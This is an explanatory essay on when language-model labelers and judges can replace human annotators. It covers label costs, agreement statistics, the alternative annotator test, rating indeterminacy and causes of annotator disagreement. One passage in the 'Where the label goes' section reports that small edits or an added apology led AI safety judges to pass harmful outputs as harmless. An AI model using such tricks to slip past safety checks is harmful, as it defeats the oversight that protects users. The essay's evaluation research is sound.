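# Which evaluative judgments should stay with humans when AI labelers are cheaper

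## What is handed over when an AI labeler replaces a person?

Building and running a chatbot takes a very large number of small judgments about text, such as which of two answers is better, whether a reply is harmful, or whether a summary is accurate. Paid human annotators used to make nearly all of these judgments. Language models now make many of them, usually at a small fraction of the price, and developers have to choose which ones still need a person.

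A user might tell a chatbot that her mother died three weeks ago and that her friends have stopped calling. The chatbot produces two candidate replies. One repeats back what she said and asks what the evenings are like. The other offers condolences, remarks that everyone goes through this, and lists four steps for coping, starting with a bereavement group. A crowdworker, a grief counsellor, the developer's policy staff, or the woman herself could say which reply is better, and another language model could do so within seconds.

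Labelers would probably not all agree. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected ratings of 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another tries to help. Experts, crowdworkers and language models answered the same 21 questions, drawn from four questionnaires. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, median agreement was 0.58 among the experts, 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts called it dismissive, but one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's feelings.

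The AI model looks like the better stand-in for a counsellor. But in one of the four datasets, the people seeking support had also rated how the replies made them feel. Across six questions, agreement with their answers was 0.33 for the crowdworkers and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues warn that crowdworkers and support seekers may simply both rate generously, which would produce agreement without any insight. Even if that explains some of the agreement, it matters whose opinion of the reply the developer wants.

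An evaluative judgment is a verdict on how good, correct, safe or fitting something is, recorded as a score, a class or a preference. An AI labeler is a language model that makes a judgment that a person would otherwise have made, and an AI judge is an AI labeler that scores or compares the outputs of AI models. The panel is the group of people whose judgments serve as the reference, such as three experts or a few hundred crowdworkers. A rubric, or codebook, is a set of written rules for how annotators should judge.

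*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic operation of an AI judge as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing judged, C is the context supplied with it, and ŷ is the verdict. Here x is the pair of replies and C is the conversation plus the rubric. Everything else has to come from what the model learned in training. Newer judges can search the web or run code before they decide, which helps them check a claimed drug dosage or a piece of software, but not how the woman felt when she read the reply, unless somebody asked her.

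### Where the label goes

One use of labels is to train chatbots, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. Annotators rank outputs. The developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output, then fits a reward model, which can score any output, including ones nobody ranked. Finally, training adjusts the chatbot so that its outputs earn higher scores. Suppose the annotators slightly prefer replies that list coping steps. The reward model will apply that preference to conversations no annotator saw, and training will push the chatbot towards such replies. Random errors in the labels mostly cancel out, but a consistent preference does not, and more labels from the same source only reinforce it.

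Developers also use labels to evaluate models. An error in these labels distorts what people believe about a model without changing the model itself, so a developer may keep the worse of two versions. If the labeler overrates both versions equally, their ranking stays the same, but if it favours the style of one, the ranking may flip. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from the social sciences, where random error reduces a measure's reliability and systematic error reduces its validity. They argue that research on AI judges has paid far more attention to reliability.

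The remaining use is as a gate, where a label can decide whether a reply reaches the user, a comment stays on a platform, or a company ships a new model. Errors at a gate don't average out, because each wrong verdict takes effect by itself. Chehbouni and colleagues cite an experiment in which small changes to harmful outputs led AI safety judges to pass up to 100% of them as harmless. In another, adding an apology could be enough to mislead the judge.

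Training a classifier on AI labels can also make its errors harder to catch in review. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, using either 3,800 human labels or 24,774 labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The classifiers trained on AI labels did better on three of the four underlying models. But they made 11% to 30% of their mistakes with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. A moderation team that reviewed only the cases the classifier was unsure about would therefore see a smaller share of the mistakes made by classifiers trained on AI labels.

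### How AI models came to do the judging

The first widely used chatbots learned from human preferences. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. The same year, Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Later in 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares replies using written principles, and its preferences replace human ones in training.

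The evidence that justified using AI judges for measurement came in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues reported in their MT-Bench study that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about 80% of the time, roughly as often as people agreed with one another. That figure is for a model and a set of replies that are now long out of date. In *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?* (2024), Reiter expected AI to replace most ratings by crowdworkers and some of the error-marking done by experts, but he thought it could not replace trials that measure a system's effects on its real users. His example was a program meant to help people stop smoking, which a randomised trial showed to be ineffective. By late 2026, according to You and colleagues, AI verdicts had become the basis for comparing models, producing reward signals for training, and filtering synthetic data.

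### What a label costs

Price drove much of the shift from human to AI labelers. AI is much cheaper for routine work, though the difference depends on which model is used and how much of the human work is usable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and language models could tell whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers had to pay every crowdworker but could use only some of the answers, which more than doubled the price of each usable answer. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) priced labels that record what a text praises or criticises. A model run on the researchers' own machines would cost almost nothing per example, while one of the most expensive commercial models would cost nearly as much as crowdworkers.

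Experts cost far more. In October 2026 recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to physicists and $120 to software engineers for help in training AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. The price per label also depends on how long each judgment takes. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers assess AI-written legal work. The median time was 1.92 minutes to choose between two drafts and 4.73 minutes to score work against a rubric. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on where they had recruited them, though much of that time was donated. The lawyers' prices below are based on these times and rates.

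| Who judges | What | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Hostility in a comment | $0.001 per label | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Crowdworker | Hostility in a comment | $0.083 per label | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Crowdworker | Meaning of "they" | $0.41 per label, $0.93 per usable label | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |
| Self-hosted model | Praise or criticism | At most $0.0025 per example | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
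| GPT-5.2 Pro | Praise or criticism | About $0.36 per example | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| Three crowdworkers | Praise or criticism | £0.41 per example | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| Lawyer | Choice between two legal drafts | About $4 or $32 | Yang and colleagues |
| Lawyer | Rubric score for one draft | About $10 or $79 | Yang and colleagues |

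The rows are not directly comparable because a legal draft is much longer than a TikTok comment and would also cost more for an AI to label. Headline cost ratios may also be overstated. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) estimates that labelling the emotions in about 42,000 lines of lyrics would cost A$87,500 with people and under A$75 with AI. At the stated rates (A$25 an hour, 120 lines an hour), A$87,500 would pay for ten people to label every line. Three labels per line, which is closer to what the study describes, would cost A$26,250, still 350 times the AI cost.

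### What the price leaves out

According to Coyne's paper, annotators can contribute quite different things to a system. This gives reason to doubt that human and AI labels are interchangeable, which a price comparison assumes.

A label can be evidence about a fact. If the second reply to the grieving woman names a bereavement group that closed last year, the reply is wrong no matter who labels it. For this purpose, only the labeler's accuracy matters, so an AI labeler that has passed a suitable test can replace a person.

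A label can also be evidence of how people react. Whether the woman would feel understood, or whether most people in a community would find a joke offensive, depends on those people, and an AI labeler can only predict their reactions. Its predictions may well be good, and better than an expert's, but nobody will know unless someone keeps collecting real reactions to compare them with.

Finally, a label can be a decision that the labeler has the authority to make. Suppose the woman asks the chatbot to speak as her mother. Reasonable people disagree about whether a chatbot should do that, and no fact or survey settles the question. On Coyne's account, people have authority when who they are makes their decision a reason for the developer to act, even if the developer thinks they chose badly. Accuracy doesn't confer this authority, just as predicting an election perfectly doesn't entitle a pollster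 to decide it.

Annotators have rarely had any such authority so far. Coyne thinks that a lone annotator has none, and that a group could acquire it only if it were a random or representative selection of the population and the developer had consented to its role. Coyne argues that a company could leave annotators independent even though it pays them and picks the questions, as governments do with some agencies they create. A company could do this, but InstructGPT's researchers said their annotators were there to reproduce the researchers' own preferences. Such labels are evidence of what the developer would have said, and the authority stays with the developer. Replacing those annotators with an AI model therefore takes no decision away from the public. Replacement does take something away where a company has promised people a say or ought to have given them one. Coyne also warns of companies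 that advertise independent judgment while keeping control, and so appear to shed responsibility for the results.

### Counting agreement

Developers usually check an AI labeler by comparing its labels with a panel's, and the result depends heavily on how they count.

Suppose two annotators sort 100 chatbot replies into harmful and safe. Each marks five as harmful, but only one reply is marked harmful by both. They agree that 91 others are safe, so their percent agreement is 92%, even though they agree on only one of the nine replies that at least one of them marked harmful. Krippendorff's alpha accounts for the agreement expected by chance. Its formula is α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected if the same marks were assigned at random. Here D<sub>o</sub> is 0.08. Because only 10 of the 200 marks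 are "harmful", D<sub>e</sub> is about 0.095, so alpha is 0.16, not far above chance. If each annotator had marked 50 replies as harmful, with the same eight disagreements, D<sub>e</sub> would be about 0.50 and alpha would be 0.84.

A labeler that calls every reply safe has even higher raw agreement, matching each annotator on 95% of the replies. But it identifies no unsafe replies, and its alpha is just below zero.

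Correlation, the other common measure, measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a panel gives four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and an AI judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though the two never give the same score. The version of alpha for numerical scores is 0.71. The shift doesn't change which reply is chosen as best, but if a rule blocks every reply scoring below 3, using the AI judge's scores lets through one reply that the panel's scores would have blocked.

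Published figures show the same gaps. Hakimi and colleagues' crowdworkers had raw agreement of 81% to 98% when counted class by class, but an alpha of only 0.43 to 0.49. Kumar and colleagues found that F1, a popular accuracy score, could reach 100% on all nine questions of one questionnaire, depending on where they divided the seven-point scale into "yes" and "no". A low alpha is not always a problem. Coyne points out that agreement is a sensible check when annotators are all tracking one fact, but not when they are there to report a population's varied reactions or to exercise authority.

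### Ways of dividing the work

A developer who has both kinds of labeler available can combine them in several ways:

- AI alone. Hakimi and colleagues' 24,774 training labels came from GPT-5.2 with no person checking each one, although people labelled the comments that tested the resulting classifiers.
- People alone, as with the lawyers' judgments in *JudgmentBench*.
- People on a sample. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) had an AI judge score how well participants comforted someone, on six dimensions fixed in advance. Independent raters then picked the more empathic of two conversations, which showed whether the scores matched what people prefer.
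- People on escalated cases, those that the AI labeler passes on. The lyrics study sends about 74% of its material to AI and estimates a saving of 70% in human labour.
- People writing the rules that AI applies, as in Constitutional AI. The rule-writers keep the general decision and give up its application to each case.

Real projects mix these. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching (*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, 2026). Teaching experts helped write the criteria, an AI judge scored replies against them, and experts and developers also reviewed replies. The experts grew tired of the repetitive tasks and had trouble designing criteria because they knew too little about how such systems work.

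## How can one show that an AI labeler may stand in for people?

Before replacing annotators with an AI labeler, a developer usually has both label the same items and reports how closely their labels match. That score depends on the people as much as on the model, and a high or low score can have very different explanations.

### One judge, two panels

How well an AI judge agrees with people can depend on which people it is compared with. SummEval is a public collection of 1,600 summaries, written by sixteen systems that each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had an AI judge score the same summaries and compared its scores with each panel's separately. The judge's correlation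 with the experts' average was between 0.43 and 0.61, depending on the quality being scored, while its correlation with the crowdworkers' average was between 0.03 and 0.07.

The crowdworkers were consistent with one another, so carelessness does not explain the gap. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. Correlations between raters also give an estimate of a panel's reliability, meaning how well its average would match that of a second panel recruited in the same way. If single raters correlate at R<sub>1</sub>, the reliability of k raters is kR<sub>1</sub>/(1 + (k − 1)R<sub>1</sub>). For coherence, R<sub>1</sub> was 0.493 among the crowdworkers, so five of them have a reliability of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the three experts.

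Researchers often correct a correlation for noisy labels by dividing it by the square root of the panel's reliability, the highest correlation any judge could achieve given the noise. Here the correction raises the judge's correlation with the crowd on coherence from 0.030 to 0.033.

Larger judges agreed more with the experts but hardly more with the crowd, which makes a weak judge a less likely explanation. Narayanan tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, though the 3-billion model did worse than the 1.5-billion one. The correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the largest judge did.

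The experts and the crowd seem to have measured different things. The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would give. The article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, against about 6% by chance, so crowdworkers tended to give all sixteen summaries of an article similar marks. A developer who wants to know which system writes better summaries can learn almost nothing from this crowd, however reliable its scores are.

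None of this shows that the experts were right. The experts also scored everything twice and could see one another's first scores in the second round, while the crowdworkers scored once and alone. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) among the experts was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowd's 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. Narayanan could not say whether the people or the procedure caused the gap, and tested only one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template. A judge that had seen examples of the crowd's scores might have matched them better.

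In machine translation, Freitag and colleagues reported in 2021 that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently, and that some automatic scores followed the professionals more closely. Few datasets can be used to check for such a split. Of 13 resources that Narayanan examined, only SummEval supported the whole comparison summary by summary. Two others also had identifiable panels rating the same items, but all the responses came from a single model, so nobody could check whether the panels told better systems from worse ones. Many of the rest merge their annotators or don't record which group each one came from.

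A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 chatbot answers three times each. One gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and the other for 92%. Their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average score from nine human raters.

### Comparing the AI with one more person

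Even the correlation of 0.55 with SummEval's experts is hard to interpret by itself. A single expert's scores had an average correlation of 0.76 with those of the other two, so another expert would have been a better match than the AI judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this kind of comparison into a pass-or-fail test of whether the AI represents a panel about as well as the panel's own members do. It works as follows:

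1. At least three people and the AI label the same randomly chosen items. Fifty to a hundred items are often enough.
2. The researcher sets one annotator aside and, for each item, checks whether the AI's label or that annotator's label is closer to the labels of everyone else. For categories, closeness is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label. For scores, it is the typical distance from theirs.
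3. The researcher works out the share of items on which the AI was at least as close as the annotator (ρ<sup>f</sup>), and the share on which the annotator was at least as close as the AI (ρ<sup>h</sup>). Ties count towards both.
4. Because people cost more, the researcher subtracts an allowance, ε, from the annotator's share. The AI wins against that annotator if a statistical test shows that ρ<sup>f</sup> is greater than ρ<sup>h</sup> − ε.
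5. The researcher does the same for every other annotator, with a stricter standard of significance to make up for running several tests.
6. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three crowdworkers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, and an AI labeler each sort the same 100 chatbot replies into harmful and safe. The researcher first sets Ana aside and checks whether her labels or the AI's better match Ben's and Cleo's. Ana and the AI tie wherever they give the same label. They also tie where Ben and Cleo disagree, because any label matches exactly one of them. Of the remaining replies, those where the AI disagrees with all three people count against it, and those where Ana disagrees with Ben, Cleo and the AI count in the AI's favour.

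Say that the AI stands alone on six replies, Ana on nine, Ben on five and Cleo on none. With an allowance of 0.1, the results are:

| Set aside | AI at least as close (ρ<sup>f</sup>) | Person at least as close (ρ<sup>h</sup>) | p-value | AI wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.0006 | Yes |
| Ben | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.004 | Yes |
| Cleo | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.049 | No |

Cleo's p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Calderon and colleagues recommend a correction that, with three tests, lowers the threshold for the largest p-value to 0.027. The AI wins against two of the three people and passes.

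The result in this example depended heavily on the allowance. An allowance of 0.1 means that the AI may be the worse match on up to ten more replies in a hundred than the person it is compared with. With no allowance, the AI would beat nobody, and with 0.2 it would beat all three people. Calderon and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data when they varied the allowance for four models on ten datasets. Below 0.05, every model failed on all but one of the datasets, and above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset.

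Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts are expensive and harder to match. A model may therefore replace experts while falling further short of them than it could with crowdworkers. That may be reasonable for sorting restaurant reviews, but less so for reading skin lesions, and they say the choice of margin should take into account how serious mistakes would be.

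The six models tested date from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the pattern of failures is still useful. On SummEval's expert ratings, no model passed with instructions alone, even though GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the experts', about the same as that of Narayanan's best judge. When the prompt included four scored examples, two models passed.

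Results also varied within a single dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On replies offering emotional support to queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but all of them failed on the same four of the ten questions. Those questions tended to need more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. A developer who tested an AI labeler only on sensitivity would have missed these failures.

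When most items have the same label, an AI labeler can pass the test without telling good items from bad ones. SummEval's experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, so a labeler that gave every summary a 5 would have passed. Mistral 7B, a small model, did pass, mainly because it gave mostly 5s. A labeler that calls every reply safe raises the same problem. Calderon and colleagues' remedy is to give rare labels more weight.

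The test also favours the majority view on the panel. A labeler that always gave the majority's answer would get a perfect score, and in the example above the AI could never gain by siding with a lone dissenter. A researcher who thinks the dissenter may have noticed something can give minority labels more weight, but must decide to do so in advance.

Choosing poor annotators makes the test easier to pass. Calderon and colleagues admit that their procedure can't fully prevent this. They ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed with each other, and to use a small allowance when agreement is low.

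### When more than one label is defensible

So far we have assumed that each annotator has one opinion about each item. But someone who reads a sarcastic joke may think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable labels, depending on what the rubric means by toxic. If the form allows only one answer, the annotator has to pick one, and the data don't show the doubt. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can lead a developer to choose the wrong AI judge.

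Suppose ten annotators read the joke. Four think only "not toxic" is defensible, and six think either label is. When they have to choose one, all six give the joke the benefit of the doubt, so the form records ten votes for "not toxic". Suppose two AI judges also label the joke, ten times each. The literal judge never detects a toxic reading and answers "not toxic" every time. The careful judge finds both labels defensible in six runs, matching the six annotators, but when it has to choose, it answers "toxic" in three of those six.

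Scored against the recorded votes, the literal judge is perfect and the careful judge is wrong 30% of the time. But suppose a platform for children wants to remove anything that at least half of its annotators could reasonably call toxic. Six of the ten could reasonably call the joke toxic, so the platform should remove it. The careful judge would do so, but a developer who relied on the recorded votes would have picked the literal judge, which would keep the joke.

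Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people answer, one can't recover the labels annotators found defensible from their forced answers unless the instructions specify how to answer when in doubt. Ten votes for "not toxic" could come from ten people who were sure or from ten who were unsure. Adding annotators doesn't help, because they would face the same forced choice.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Choosing a judge by its agreement with forced answers gave results up to 31% worse than choosing by the full sets of defensible labels. An earlier version of the study tested eight models. On a toxicity task, Mistral Small was the best judge by the full sets but ranked second to last by forced answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced answers.

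This evidence is partly simulated, which is an important limitation. The existing datasets recorded only the one label each person was forced to choose, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed various probabilities that someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other, within the range they measured in AI judges. The best standard measure, which compares the full spread of people's answers with the judge's, did nearly as well as their own measure until that probability reached 20% to 30%. They did not measure how often real annotators would accept both labels, but it may well be often when a rubric leaves "toxic" undefined.

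The easiest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell annotators to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. When they compare two replies, the option can be a "tie". Where that isn't possible, annotators can mark every label they would defend, though this takes more effort. A developer who already has a large set of forced answers can collect both kinds of answer for a small part of it. In the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to recover most of the benefit.

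If annotators mark every defensible label, the platform can also decide for itself how to treat borderline jokes, so a children's site and a comedy forum can apply different rules to the same labels. Annotators who must pick one label make that decision for the platform, probably without realising it, and the AI judge that matches them best will tend to treat borderline jokes the same way. The alternative annotator test doesn't solve this problem if its annotators had to pick one label, because it compares the AI with those picks.

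### When the people are the weaker labelers

All these comparisons use the panel as the standard, so the AI cannot score better than the panel as a whole. Testing whether it is better requires a standard more reliable than the panel's judgments.

*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI judge with human reviewers at Airbnb, where a language model writes notes on customers' cases for the support staff. An expert auditor checked the notes on 522 cases to see whether they covered the customer's problem, recorded what the staff had promised, and were true to the conversation. An AI judge based on GPT-4o answered the same questions, and so did human annotators, who went through the cases three times and whose majority verdict was used.

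The AI judge matched or beat the annotators on every measure but one, and worked about 15 times faster. Most notes were sound, so precision and recall evidently refer to the faulty ones. Recall is then the share of faulty notes that a labeler caught, and precision is the share of the notes it flagged that were in fact faulty.

| Question | Labeler | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
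| Customer's problem | AI judge | 0.974 | 0.941 | 0.593 |
| Customer's problem | People | 0.959 | 0.654 | 0.630 |
| Staff's promises | AI judge | 0.965 | 0.389 | 0.583 |
| Staff's promises | People | 0.965 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Truthfulness | AI judge | 0.935 | 0.410 | 0.727 |
| Truthfulness | People | 0.929 | 0.333 | 0.456 |

Both labelers look excellent and almost identical when judged by accuracy. But on promises and truthfulness, more than half of each labeler's alarms were false, so approving every note would have been more accurate than using either one. The other columns show more useful differences. On truthfulness, the AI judge caught nearly three-quarters of the faulty notes, while the annotators caught fewer than half. On the customer's problem, the annotators caught slightly more faulty notes but raised many more false alarms.

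These rates appear to be based on only about 27 notes that missed the customer's problem, 12 that left out a promise and 22 that were untruthful. Of the 12 that left out a promise, the AI judge would have caught seven and the annotators four. A single auditor also decided which notes were faulty. So the audit is modest evidence that the AI judge was better, but it does show that three passes by paid annotators can miss most of the faults they are looking for.

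Without the auditor, Airbnb might have measured the AI judge by its agreement with the annotators, and every faulty note that only the AI judge caught would have counted as an error by the AI. Calderon and colleagues have a version of their test for this situation, in which one trusted expert labels a set of items and the researcher compares the AI with each non-expert to see whose labels are closer to the expert's.

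Annotators can also share a bias, which adding more annotators doesn't remove. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment with chatbot outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive outputs, and assertiveness also distorted their marking of errors, which should have depended only on content. Their overall preferences reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistency. The study also found preliminary evidence that training on such preferences makes chatbots more assertive.

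The models in that experiment are long out of date, but the weakness it found was in the annotators. An AI labeler that also favored confident answers would agree with them more closely and be more likely to pass the alternative annotator test. Measuring the panel's reliability or the AI's agreement with it would not reveal the problem. For factual accuracy, the reference should therefore come from people who have looked up the facts, even if the budget allows only a few of them.

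### What a passed test licenses

A developer who has run such a test can claim that one version of a model, with a specific prompt, may replace a member of a named panel on a specific task. The claim may not hold if any of these changes. The judge that tracked SummEval's experts would have been a useless substitute for its crowdworkers, and models that could assess the colour of a skin lesion assessed its shape poorly. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately and reporting how many the model passes, such as three out of five, but they have no good answer for a developer with hundreds of domains.

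A claim that an AI labeler can stand in for people should specify the model version and the prompt, because small changes to either can reverse the result. Adding four examples to the prompt turned a fail into a pass on SummEval, and one of Narayanan's larger models did worse than a smaller one. When a provider updates its model, the developer has to run the test again. The developer can reuse the old human labels if they have stayed private, since the model may have seen public ones in training.

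For the chatbot that answers grieving users, the developer might have three grief counsellors label 100 replies as dismissive or not, with a "maybe" option and instructions for using it. If an AI labeler passes, it can replace counsellors like these on that question, for the kinds of conversation in the sample. The developer would need a different panel to learn whether users felt dismissed. No panel's labels can establish who should decide whether the chatbot may speak as a user's dead mother.

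## Does disagreement among annotators mean that people should decide?

One simple way to divide the work is to give AI the items people would agree on and give people the rest. That would still leave people with many items to judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items in three benchmarks by how much human raters agreed. On every criterion, consensus was partial or low for more than a third of the items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed only about a quarter of the time.

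But a split vote is a poor guide to whether another person would help, because it can have different causes. Suppose five annotators judge the reply that offers the grieving woman condolences and four steps for coping, and three of them call it dismissive.

### Why annotators disagree

One of the five may have been careless, and skimmed the reply or clicked the wrong button. The rubric may be unclear about whether unrequested advice counts as dismissive. The annotators may be truly divided, because some people find a list of steps cold and others find it useful. Or the case may be hard. If the rubric asks whether the reply would make the woman less likely to keep talking, the question has an answer, but none of the five can easily work it out.

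| Cause | How a developer can check | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Have the same people label the item again | Training, quality control, discarding bad labels |
| Unclear rule | Rewrite the rule and have people label again | A clearer rubric |
| Real division | See whether people stand by their answers under a clear rule | Recording how people divide, then choosing a policy |
| Hard case | Give someone more time, knowledge or information | A better-informed judgment, not more votes |

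Carelessness is probably common among annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks, though some of them may have been undecided rather than careless. Incomplete work can also look like a difference of opinion. One annotator in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items.

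*VariErr NLI* (2024) tried to separate mistakes from real differences. Annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a reason for each label. Later they judged whether their own and their colleagues' reasons made sense. In one example, four reasons supported "contradicts" and one supported "follows". The annotator who wrote the reason for "follows" did not stand by it on review, so the researchers counted that label as a mistake. The method is slow, as each annotator spent about 26 hours labelling 500 items and another 15 hours checking.

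It can be hard to tell from labels alone whether annotators disagree because the policy is unclear or because some of them misread the instructions. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They fitted a simple set of rules to each person's labels to show which features of a conversation led that person to call it unsafe. Some people had marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to rate only the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, and the policy didn't specify whether that was good enough. Better training would help with the misreading, but reducing the disagreement over changing the subject would require a better policy.

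Groups of annotators also differed in the same data. When a user claimed that the Earth is flat, the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this response unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues admit that it is hard to distinguish an unclear rule from a real division of opinion, since clarifying a rule often means taking a side.

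When people compare chatbot replies, much of their disagreement seems to be a matter of taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two large collections of human preferences, in which annotators diverged on 39% and 24% of the pairs. They read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Reply length played a part in 38% of the sampled pairs from one collection and 44% from the other, and an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%. Errors in the replies, which people can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%.

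Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. However, their list of causes did not include carelessness, and they inferred the causes from the text without asking anyone. They showed that most pairs that divided annotators gave people good reasons to differ, but not that those reasons caused the disagreement.

Patterns in each person's labels are better evidence. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement came mainly from stable tendencies of individual annotators, some of whom were consistently stricter than others. Careless labeling would not produce such consistency. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all be right.

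People often disagree about items they don't find hard. In GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, three to five people labelled each comment for emotion. They could mark a comment as very unclear, but did so in fewer than 2% of their annotations. Yet Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* that the annotators agreed fully on only 13.6% of the comments. A developer who relied on annotators to flag doubtful cases would have missed most of the disagreement.

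### Do people and AI models disagree about the same texts?

If people disagree because a rule is unclear or a text is ambiguous, AI labelers should have trouble in the same places. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this by repeating text-classification tasks from 14 published political science studies, such as finding attacks on an opponent in campaign messages and emotive language in parliamentary speeches. For each study, they drew 100 texts at random and wrote a codebook from the description in the article. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science or public policy, and 13 AI models, from Mistral 7B (released in May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), each labelled every text separately.

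Agreement among the three people (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.87 for attacks on opponents to −0.02 for emotive language, which is no better than chance. Nakamura and colleagues divided the studies at an alpha of 0.4, giving two groups of seven. The table below also shows how much the models disagreed with one another, measured as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. The measure is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

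| | Studies with higher human agreement | Studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between people and each model, except Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' match with one person when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Models' match with one person when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models when people were unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
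| Disagreement among models when people were split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The models, except Mistral 7B, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. They also matched one annotator's label less often on texts where the other two annotators disagreed. Random mistakes would not cause this, because the third annotator's label would be as reliable on those texts as on any others.

Expertise did not remove the disagreement. For two of the studies, five specialists with doctorates labelled the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other on 93% of the first set and 60% of the second, where chance agreement would have been 50%. If a developer had sent the contested texts to one specialist, another might well have reversed the labels.

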